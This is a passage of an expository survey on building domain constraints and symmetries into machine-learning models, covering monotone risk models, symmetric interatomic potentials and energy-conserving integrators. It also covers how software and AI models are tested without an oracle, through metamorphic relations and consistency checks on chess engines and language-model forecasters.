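Even when the expert is right about the direction of an effect, the constraint does not determine its size. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied 435 patients from a British bladder cancer trial. The cancer came back in 45.1% of those at the mildest stage, 28.4% at the next and 18.8% at the third, the opposite of what guidelines predict. For a model that uses only the stage, the closest fit whose predicted risk never falls as the stage gets worse gives everyone the overall rate, 35.2%, which removes the suspicious pattern but also makes the model ignore the stage.

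Their full model, which had 18 features and constraints on seven, behaved similarly. Without constraints, raising a patient's stage by one step lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases. The constraints reduced this to zero, but stage fell to 17th of the 18 features in importance, and carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour, came last. Abbas and colleagues consider this correct, since a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect.

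That depends on why the pattern was reversed. They think the most likely reason is that doctors treated advanced cancers more aggressively, as with asthma, but they could not separate the effect of treatment from that of severity in their data. They also cite evidence that among patients on long-term BCG, which provokes an immune response in the bladder, stage predicts whether the cancer progresses or kills, while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict whether it returns. So experts may be right that a higher stage is more dangerous but wrong that it makes recurrence more likely in these patients. If so, the constraint would build an error into a model for them.

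In other cases the constraint probably just removes noise. In the same trial, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors expect, yet increasing the number of tumours lowered the unconstrained model's predicted risk in 19.7% of cases. Caruana's pneumonia model predicted a drop in risk after age 100, where there were very few patients, and he used monotonicity to remove it.

Risk does not always move in one direction as a feature increases. In the pneumonia data, risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, and for body temperatures well below or above normal, so a monotonicity constraint in either direction would be false for these features. A doctor could instead require that risk never falls as temperature moves further from the normal range. Koklev recommends leaving age unconstrained in credit models because its effect is often U-shaped.

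The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on another feature. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer the model gave the youngest the highest risk. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers. If they are right, the constraint "risk never falls with age" is false for patients with cancer, even though it is true of patients as a whole.

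Accuracy on held-out data often can't settle these disputes. A mistake would have been obvious on Give Me Some Credit, where reversing the constraints lowered the AUC by 21.2%. But in the bladder cancer study, the AUC was 0.718 without the constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though some of the constraints contradicted the data. The eleven unconstrained features made up for the lost information. To find out whether the experts were right about stage, researchers would need to compare similar patients who received different treatments.

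A monotonicity constraint applies only when all other features stay fixed, so a monotone model can still predict a lower average risk for patients with worse disease if they also tend to differ in another feature, such as receiving more intensive treatment. For a similar reason, a monotone credit score can still disadvantage a whole group. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that guaranteeing monotonicity does not guarantee fairness, because it does not control error rates across groups.

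### What regulators ask for

Chen and Ye write that even the most accurate model will not be accepted without monotonicity. American bank regulators are less strict. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, replacing guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

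The new guidance's sections on developing and validating models recommend that banks check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. These sections do not mention monotonicity, but a monotonicity constraint can help with checking the design and assumptions because it is an assumption that a reviewer can read and question.

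Koklev cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires lenders to give customers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A monotone model makes this duty to explain easier to meet, because the lender can tell a rejected applicant that having less debt would never have counted against them.

When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the American guidance also advises banks to evaluate that judgment by comparing predictions with outcomes. This would catch a reversed constraint like Koklev's. It would also have flagged the rule that asthma never lowers the risk of death, because the hospital's records contradicted it.

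## What is guaranteed when an invariance is built in?

Physicists have no serious doubt that rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged, whereas experts can be wrong about whether a feature should raise or lower a score. Designers can also build this invariance into a network, so no verifier has to prove it afterwards. Molecular energy is therefore a good case for studying how much a true and exact invariance guarantees.

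The networks here are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. They are much faster than the quantum-mechanical methods chemists would otherwise use. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy, −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position, and a simulation uses the forces to move the atoms. Moving, turning or reflecting the whole molecule leaves the energy unchanged, and so does swapping two atoms of the same element. The forces are equivariant, which means they turn with the molecule.

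### How designers make an invariance exact

One method is to average a network's output over every transformation. If φ is any network and G is a group of |G| transformations, the averaged network is

f(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ φ(g·x), summed over every g in G

Suppose φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂, and the group consists of swapping the inputs and leaving them alone. The average of x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ + 2x₁ is 1.5(x₁ + x₂), which swapping the inputs does not change. Averaging over the group makes any φ invariant, because transforming the input only changes the order of the terms in the sum. However, as *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) points out, the sum quickly becomes impossible to compute as the group grows. Thirty identical atoms have about 2.7 × 10³² orderings, and there are infinitely many rotations.

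*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves that averaging over a much smaller set can be enough, if the set transforms with the input. For translations, the set needs only one member. We centre the molecule at the origin before running the network, so the network receives the same numbers wherever the molecule started.

A second method is to give the network only quantities that are already invariant, such as the distances between atoms. This can lose information. If an atom has two neighbours, each one unit away, its distances to them are the same whether they are side by side or on opposite sides of it.

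Equivariant layers keep this information by carrying arrows as well as numbers. For example, a layer could give atom i the arrow

vᵢ = Σ w(dᵢⱼ) · (rⱼ − rᵢ), summed over its neighbours j

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two atoms and w is a learned function. Turning the molecule turns every rⱼ − rᵢ and leaves the distances alone, so vᵢ turns too. The arrow's length stays the same, and the network can use it to calculate the energy. With w equal to 1, two neighbours on opposite sides give an arrow of length 0, while two that are almost side by side give one of nearly 2. Designers have to choose each operation carefully. Applying ReLU to each coordinate, for instance, would turn the arrow (−1, 0) into (0, 0) but leave (1, 0) as it is, although the two differ only by a half turn.

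A network that carries directional information through its layers can need much less training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, reports that the equivariant network NequIP matched or beat the force accuracy of an earlier model for water and ice with 133 training configurations, where the earlier model used 133,500. It also cautions that the usual comparison models were already invariant under rotation, so the gain measures the value of the directional information, not of invariance itself.

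### How much the symmetry leaves open

A molecule of N atoms has 3N coordinates. Three numbers fix its position and three more fix its orientation, leaving 3N − 6 to describe its shape (3N − 5 if the atoms lie in a straight line). For water, this reduces nine numbers to three, such as the two bond lengths and the angle between them. For a molecule of 100 atoms, it reduces 300 to 294.

The energy can still be any function of the remaining numbers, as long as swapping identical atoms doesn't change it. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that if a network can approximate any function, its average over a group can still approximate any function with that symmetry. This is good for accuracy because the network can still represent the correct function, but it can also represent incorrect ones. An exactly invariant network could predict that water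 is most stable with its atoms in a straight line, or that every molecule has zero energy.

If the energy does not change when the whole molecule moves or rotates, and the forces are the negative gradient of that energy, then the forces are guaranteed to sum to zero and produce no net torque. An isolated molecule at rest therefore can't start drifting or spinning by itself.

This still depends on choosing the right symmetry. A molecule in an electric field usually changes energy when it rotates, so a network that ignored its orientation would be wrong, like the excessively invariant digit classifiers. The designer has to include the field as an input and build in invariance only to rotations of the molecule and field together.

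### A simulation can preserve structure and still be wrong

Numerical analysts also build properties of the exact solution into their methods, and for simple equations we can see precisely how much this achieves. Take a weight on a spring, with units chosen so that its position q and momentum p obey

dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q

Its energy, (q² + p²)/2, never changes. The state (q, p) moves round a circle at one radian per unit of time.

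The simplest method, explicit Euler, takes steps of length h:

q_new = q + hp and p_new = p − hq

Squaring and adding gives q_new² + p_new² = (1 + h²)(q² + p²). With h = 0.1, every step multiplies the energy by 1.01, so after 1,000 steps the energy is about 21,000 times too large.

Symplectic Euler updates the momentum first and uses the new value to update the position:

p_new = p − hq and q_new = q + h·p_new

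A method is symplectic if it preserves a certain geometric structure, which in this example is area. A patch of starting states in the plane of q and p may change shape, but its area stays the same. Symplectic Euler also exactly preserves q² + p² − hqp, which is close to twice the energy. If the weight starts at q = 1 and p = 0, the energy therefore stays within about 5% of its initial value forever. The general reason, given in *From retraction maps to symplectic-momentum numerical integrators* (2024), is that a symplectic method behaves as if it were solving slightly altered equations with their own conserved energy.

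The position, however, goes wrong. Each step advances the cycle by 2·arcsin(h/2), or 0.1000417 radians, instead of 0.1, so the simulated weight swings about 0.04% too fast. Near time 7,500, after some 1,200 swings, it is half a cycle ahead and reaches one end of its path when the real weight reaches the other, although the energy still looks fine. We can detect this error because we have the equations. Halving h cuts the error in frequency to a quarter.

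A theorem by Ge and Marsden limits when a numerical method can preserve both area and energy. According to *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, the theorem shows that any symplectic method that conserves energy computes the exact path, possibly with the wrong timing. *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) adds the condition that the system has no other independent conserved quantity. The theorem holds because a symplectic method follows some energy function of its own, and if it also conserves the true energy, the two functions must agree except for a rescaling that affects speed. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* states that the theorem also covers methods that vary the time step. A practical method that only approximates the path must therefore usually give up one of the two properties.

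A method that turned the spring's state by 0.2 radians per step, instead of 0.1, would preserve area and energy perfectly but get the timing wrong, since the simulated spring would oscillate twice as fast as the real one.

These two properties come close to determining the motion only when the energy function is already known, and for a molecule the network has to learn that function.

### Forces that do not conserve energy

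Predicting forces directly makes a network two to three times faster than computing them as slopes of a predicted energy, so several recent models do this. The predicted forces can still rotate correctly with the molecule, but they may not be the slopes of any energy. In that case, the atoms can move around a closed loop and return with more energy than they started with.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured this with a table J that records how much each component of the forces changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces are slopes of an energy, J is symmetric. They defined

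λ = ‖J − Jᵀ‖ / (2‖J‖)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. It is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no conservative part. On water, λ was 0.004 for their best direct model, 0.015 for the general-purpose model ORB, and 0.032 for an older design.

Small values of λ matter because the energy error can build up. Suppose a ball on a spring circles in a plane, and an extra force pushes it sideways with 0.004 times the strength of the spring's pull. Here λ is also about 0.004. The ball gains 2π × 0.004, or 2.5%, of its energy on each lap, so its energy doubles in about 28 laps.

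Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained two versions of a network called PET on liquid water. One computes forces by differentiating a predicted energy, and the other predicts forces directly. The direct version's average force error was about 30% higher. In a simulation where total energy should stay constant, the direct version heated the water by about seven degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), while the temperature in the energy-based version only fluctuated around its starting value. ORB, a model they had not trained on this water data, heated the water ten times faster than the direct version of PET.

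Simulations can remove excess heat with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately restored the right temperature but made the water molecules diffuse about five times too slowly. A thermostat acting on the total kinetic energy disturbed the motion less and held the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target. But the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

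To remedy this, Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. Their combined model used direct forces for most steps and corrected them with energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run was only about 20% slower than one with direct forces alone.

### Building symmetry in or learning it

Rotational symmetry is easier to learn than energy conservation, because developers can train on rotated copies of each example. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies a symmetry would take. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the furthest important neighbour is 4 Å away. The surface of a sphere of that radius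 has room for about 20,000 distinguishable positions, a manageable number for a large dataset. Reflection needs only two copies, but reordering 30 neighbours would need 2.7 × 10³². Developers therefore almost always build reordering and translation symmetry into modern networks, and the dispute is mainly about whether to build in rotational symmetry too.

Theoretical results support building in a symmetry, provided that the symmetry holds for the task. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that this strictly improves predictions on new data for linear models. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) studies a method that predicts from similarity to known examples, and finds two sources of gain. Continuous symmetries such as rotation can reduce the number of dimensions the model has to cover.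 A finite group of k transformations divides the volume the model has to cover by up to k, which has the same effect as up to about k times as many examples. These theorems do not establish how much a large neural network gains when it already has plenty of data.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this on 400,000 simulated scenes of colliding solid objects. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget, and neither network's error fell clearly faster as the budget grew. When data was scarce, training on transformed copies made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, given enough passes through the data. But the budgets are measured in theoretical operations, and two networks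 with the same budget could differ tenfold in actual running time.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger advantage on 34 million molecular structures. In their experiments, error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and γ depends on the design.

| Network | How it treats rotation | γ | Fall in error from 10 times the computation |
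|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Learns it | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, with arrows | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, with more detailed directional features | 0.40 | 60% |

If these trends continued, the basic network would fall further behind. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change the basic network's γ, and the five extra rotated copies per example meant that training took six times as much compute.

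Symmetry alone can't explain the table, though. EGNN is exactly equivariant, yet its γ is much closer to the basic network's than to eSEN's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that γ rose within eSEN when they gave it finer directional features. The way a network represents directions therefore probably matters more than whether its final output is symmetric. They left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable, and each of their models had to fit on a single graphics processor.

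PET uses transformers and does not build in rotational symmetry. Bigi and colleagues compared the 2026 version, which has up to 730 million parameters, with leading equivariant models. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on a measure that combines missed and false discoveries, against 0.925 for eSEN, and it had the lowest error of the five models on heat conduction. They averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations for this test, which significantly changed only the predicted atomic positions. On a set of organic molecules and water, PET's energy error was lower than eSEN's in all seven categories and its force error was lower in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but probably a similar amount of computation, since each pass required less.

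A well-designed network without built-in rotation equivariance can match the best equivariant networks on average accuracy. The advantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured holds for the networks they compared, but not for every design.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known example of a move away from built-in symmetry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the architecture did not need invariance or equivariance to rotation and translation. They left both out to simplify it, and trained it on randomly rotated and shifted structures instead. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier version for protein complexes, but this is weak evidence about symmetry because they changed much else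 at the same time.

### Measuring the leftover error

A network that learns a symmetry almost never satisfies it exactly. *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2024) measures the remaining error by comparing PET's prediction for a structure with its average prediction over a grid of 18 to 150 orientations. In a simulation of one water molecule in empty space, PET's forces exerted a slight twist on the molecule, so its axis of spin slowly changed direction, which is impossible for a real isolated molecule. The molecule also pointed in some directions slightly more often than in others.

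PET was trained only on liquid water, so a lone molecule was an unusual input. In liquid water, Langer and colleagues found no measurable effect on the structure or on how fast molecules move and turn. In ice, the symmetry error in the energy differences between crystals was about 0.02 meV per molecule, compared with actual differences of about 0.3 meV. Averaging over orientations reduces the error further. They caution that no amount of testing can rule out some input for which the broken symmetry causes a grossly wrong prediction.

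Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, apply the same tests to networks with and without built-in symmetry. They rotate a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and calculate

score = exp(−(d_E + d_F))

where d_E is the average change in energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and d_F is the average error in the rotated forces, in meV/Å. A perfect model scores 1. If both errors are 0.5, the score is 0.37. They run 14 tests in all on 64 models, including one for reflection and one for whether the forces match the slope of the energy along a chemical bond.

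| Model | Rotation | Reflection | Forces match energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| eSEN-sm-direct | 0.93 | not tested | 0.01 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ORB-v3 (direct forces) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Each guarantee covers only what the designers built in. DPA-4-Pro handles rotation almost perfectly but not reflection, and eSEN-sm-direct handles rotation well but does not conserve energy.

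PET can score zero for rotation and still be highly accurate because the scale is very strict. Errors that add up to only 5 give a score below 0.01, while even the lowest force error in Hänseroth and Dreßler's own fine-tuning experiments was 55 meV/Å. Many of the models also calculate with fewer digits than MACE, which lowers their scores a little.

Small symmetry errors can still have large effects. One crystal form of titanium is unstable at low temperature, but its symmetry makes the forces on the atoms cancel exactly, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are. In the 2026 paper on PET, Bigi and colleagues report that the network's slight asymmetry caused the crystal to change into a different structure. They then used PET to adjust 256,963 crystals to lower their energy. With energy-based forces, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å and 88% to within 0.1 Å.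 They consider the loss of symmetry mostly harmless, and sometimes useful for escaping an unstable arrangement, but software that classifies crystals automatically may need looser tolerances.

### When every symmetry holds and the model fails

Hänseroth and Dreßler also took a small MACE model trained on many materials and fine-tuned it on 572 quantum-mechanical calculations for one material, molybdenum disulfide with some sulfur atoms missing. The simplest of their three fine-tuning methods, which lets all the weights change, gave the lowest force error on held-out examples and predicted well how much energy a sulfur atom needs to jump into a gap.

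They then simulated a crystal of pure sulfur at 300 kelvin with each model. With the model that had the lowest force error, the crystal reached nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The simulations with the original model and the other two fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps. The failed model had still passed the tests for rotation, reflection and energy conservation to within rounding error, because the architecture enforces these properties regardless of fine-tuning.

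Some of the tests for properties other than symmetry exposed a fault that the force error and the built-in guarantees had not revealed. One checks that the extra energy of three atoms acting together fades as one of them moves away, and the fine-tuned model failed it completely. The model's combined score for all the tests fell from 0.91 to 0.04.

But passing all the tests doesn't make a model accurate. Hänseroth and Dreßler also tested the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula in which atoms attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. It scored 0.99, higher than any of the 64 networks, although it describes real materials poorly. The tests check whether a model's energies and forces are consistent with one another, not whether they are the right size. Doubling every energy and force in the true potential would preserve all 14 properties.

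## How is software tested when nobody knows the right answer?

An engineer can test an interatomic potential by rotating a molecule and checking that the predicted energy stays the same, without knowing the correct energy. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way since at least the 1990s, and they have measured how many faults these tests find. Their experiments compare checking a few partial properties with fully checking every answer.

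### The oracle problem

To test a program, an engineer runs it on some input and decides whether the output is right. This requires an oracle, such as a table of known answers, another program or an expert. Often no oracle exists or using one is impractical, which engineers call the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) cite the computer scientist Weyuker for the view that testers cannot get an oracle in most practical situations. For example, it is hard to check that a route through a large road network is the shortest, because someone would have to rule out all the others.

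Writing a second program to predict the answers may not help. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, considers a function that reverses a list. Test code that computes the right answer for any list must also reverse the list, so it duplicates the function. It takes as much work to write as the original and may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Testing with related inputs

Chen and his co-authors proposed metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs of several runs with each other. The condition that links the outputs is a metamorphic relation. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that calculates sines. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right answer for sin(12). But for every x,

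sin(x) = sin(π − x)

so the program should return the same number for π − 12, which is about −8.858.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a relation that any correct program must satisfy, usually from the program's specification or from knowledge of the subject.
2. Choose some ordinary test inputs, for example at random, and run the program on them.
3. Transform each input as the relation prescribes, and run the program again.
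4. Compare the outputs, allowing for rounding. If they break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not reveal which.

A computer can do every step after the first. Robustness, monotonicity and invariance are all metamorphic relations. Unlike a verifier, a test checks them on only one pair of inputs at a time.

Chen and colleagues apply the method to a program that finds the shortest route between two places. If every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination should leave the length unchanged. Their buggy version replaces the recorded distance to a place whenever it finds a new route there, even if the new route is longer. Suppose town A is 1 km from B and 3 km from C, and the road from B to C is 5 km long. From A to C, the program records the direct distance of 3 km, then visits B and replaces the 3 with 1 + 5 = 6. From C to A, it reaches A first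 and returns 3. The two answers differ, so the program has a fault.

They also suggest splitting a route at one of its stops and checking that the lengths of the two parts add up to the whole. But both tests miss some faults. If the program reports every distance in miles to users who expect kilometres, the swapped routes still match and the parts still add up.

The method has found real mistakes in scientific software. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, tried it on a program for multiplying sparse matrices, which are tables of numbers that are mostly zero. The program came from a comparison of programming languages for numerical work. One relation that any such program should satisfy, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, is

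A×B + A×C = A×(B + C)

Liu's team tried 22 metamorphic relations, and 17 of them exposed a line of code that stored a 1 in the wrong place in a list. Li and colleagues list many other uses of metamorphic testing, including for compilers, search engines and self-driving cars. They report that it is the only new method in two decades to enter an international software testing standard.

### How close do relations come to an oracle?

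Liu and colleagues used a tool to make 4,733 faulty copies of five Java programs, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic or comparison operator. They then asked students with no practical testing experience to write relations for the programs. The students had three hours of training and 90 minutes per program. The students found 99 valid relations, and the trainers, who knew the specifications well, discarded 11 invalid ones.

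The researchers compared the relations with two other ways of detecting faults. One was simply to wait for a program to crash. The other was an oracle, for which they used the corrected original program. Each method had about 1,000 runs. They scored a set of relations by how much of the gap between the two it closed:

score = (found by relations − found by crashes) / (found by oracle − found by crashes)

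If crashes reveal 100 faults, the oracle 200 and the relations 190, the score is 0.9.

Only 19 of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9 on their own, and 14 scored below 0.1. They scored much higher together. The table gives the combined score of all the relations the students found for each program, and the average number needed to reach 0.9.

| Program | Seeded faults | Relations found | Needed for 0.9 | Score of all relations |
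|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest data points | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Simplifying a state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Packing items into several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Covering a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Some scores are above 1 because the transformed inputs triggered faults that the oracle's random inputs had not. Relations about the same aspect of a program tended to miss the same faults, and a set of relations from different groups usually found more.

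Three to six relations, chosen at random from those students wrote in an afternoon, did nearly as well as knowing every answer. Liu's team explain this by analogy with polynomials. Suppose the correct program computes a cubic polynomial and the faulty one computes a different polynomial of degree three or less. The two can agree on at most three inputs, so a single random input will almost certainly expose the fault. They argue that a few relations work for a similar reason, because competent programmers rarely write something very different from what they intended.

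This analogy overstates what relations can detect. The polynomial argument uses known correct values, and a relation may contain much less information than a value. If the correct function is x², then f(−x) = f(x) holds, but it also holds for 2x², x⁴ and the constant 7, so testing this relation on more inputs cannot distinguish them from x². The relations did well in the experiment partly because the tool rarely produced faults that preserved them.

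### True properties that miss faults

Hughes gives an even simpler example. Reversing a list twice should return the original list:

reverse(reverse(xs)) = xs

A function that returns its input unchanged passes this test for every list. Checking one known answer, that [1, 2, 3] should become [3, 2, 1], would reveal the error.

He then compared several kinds of property on a binary search tree. This structure stores values under keys, like phone numbers under names, and keeps smaller keys to the left and larger ones to the right. He wrote eight buggy versions of it. In one, inserting an item deletes the rest of the tree. In another, merging two trees sometimes keeps the wrong value when both contain the same key.

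Four of his properties require each operation to leave the keys in the right order. A program that always returned an empty tree would pass all four. Combined with two similar checks on the test data, these properties missed five of the eight bugs. Sixteen metamorphic properties together caught all eight, though many missed several on their own.

One of the sixteen properties states that inserting two items in either order should give a tree with the same contents. Hughes's first version was false because, if both items have the same key, the later value replaces the earlier one. Excluding equal keys makes the property true, but it then detected only one buggy implementation, while a version that states what should happen when the keys are equal detected three. Weakening a property to make it true can easily exclude the cases that reveal bugs.

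Hughes also used a simple oracle, comparing each operation with the same operation on a sorted list. The five properties based on these comparisons also found every bug, and needed about six random tests on average to expose one, compared with 56 for the metamorphic properties. Metamorphic relations can therefore substitute for a reference program, but they find bugs more slowly.

Sometimes a few relations determine an operation completely. Two are enough for merging trees. Merging an empty tree with a tree t gives t, and inserting an item into the first tree before the merge gives the same result as inserting it into the merged tree. Insertions can build every tree from the empty one, so we can work out the result of any merge step by step, starting from the known result for the empty tree. We can't work out the label of a dog photograph this way, because no similar chain of steps connects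 it to a photograph whose label follows from a rule.

For most programs, nobody can say when the list of relations is long enough. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* that testers cannot collect every property a program must have. They instead require each test input to take part in at least k relations of different forms. In their experiments on seven programs, test suites that came closer to this standard usually found more faults. Meeting the standard does not show that the relations determine the function, because it measures only how varied the testing is.

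Language models can suggest more relations, but people still have to check them. Li and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT proposed relations of varying quality for the parking system of a self-driving car. The trainers in Liu's experiment could reject an invalid relation in under a minute because they had a specification to compare it with.

### Errors that cancel

The faults in these experiments were single slips in programs that were otherwise correct. A network can be wrong in a more consistent way, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Let g be the intended function, f the network, and e(x) = f(x) − g(x) its error. Suppose a transformation T leaves the right answer unchanged, so g(Tx) = g(x). Then

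f(Tx) − f(x) = e(Tx) − e(x)

The test measures only the difference between the two outputs' errors. If the outputs differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. If they agree, both may be right, or both may be wrong by the same amount.

In the example with three towns, the two errors differed: one was 3 km and the other 0 km. A programming mistake often affects two runs differently because they go through different steps. But a network that has learned a false pattern from its data may apply it equally to both inputs. A pneumonia model that has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death will make much the same mistake for every patient with asthma, so comparing two such patients reveals little. Comparing a patient with asthma to an otherwise identical patient without it would reveal the mistake, but only to someone who already knows that asthma should not lower the risk.

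Building an invariance into a network makes e(Tx) equal to e(x) for every input x. The network then always passes the corresponding test, so the test can't reveal any errors in it. This is why the fine-tuned interatomic potential could pass the tests of its built-in symmetries even though its sulfur simulation broke down.

### Checking a chess engine

Chess engines play far better than people, so no person can serve as an oracle for their judgment of a position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They changed positions in four ways that should leave the rating the same, or nearly so, after adjusting for whose turn it was. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than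 a given amount.

| Change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

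Fluri's team also tried a search that gradually altered positions to make the ratings disagree, and it found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Averaging Leela's rating over all eight orientations of the board would remove every inconsistency in the first row of the table. It might improve the ratings a little by cancelling random errors, but it would not correct errors that Leela makes on a type of position in every orientation.

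### Checking language models

Fluri and colleagues also asked language models to predict events that had not yet happened. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to one, and rewording a question should not change the answer. The predicted world record for the men's 100 metres should never get slower in later years. Finally, the forecasts should obey Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A:

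P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A)

The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by a large margin. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer it together with the original.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite events | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
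| Trends over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The last column still shows that the instruction nearly eliminated contradictions between opposite questions but didn't reduce violations of the other two rules. Those violations rose by only five cases each, which could be chance, but there is no sign that making the model obey one rule made its forecasts more coherent overall.

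In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original defendant but granted it to the version with a worse record. The researchers think the model was more consistent here because each case had only a few features, so it could apply a simple rule. They add that the decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

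### Does consistency go with accuracy?

If consistent models are usually more accurate, consistency checks could help people choose between models before the right answers are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this link in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by applying ten checks to forecasters built from models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used questions from prediction markets and news articles whose outcomes were known but had not appeared in the models' training data. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which Koklev also used for credit models.

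More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Part of this correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with forecasting error on the two sets of questions.

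Individual checks varied a lot. The best was a rule about conditional probability,

P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B)

with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92. The check on opposite events had correlations of at least 0.60 for the market questions, but they were negative for the news questions.

Some checks are easier than others for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes three of their checks: opposite events, rewording, and a rule about averaging over evidence. Their formulas imply that it passes seven of the ten. It fails the rule above, for instance, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The three checks it fails are among the four with the highest average correlation with accuracy. This suggests testing any proposed set of properties by seeing whether a trivial function can satisfy them.

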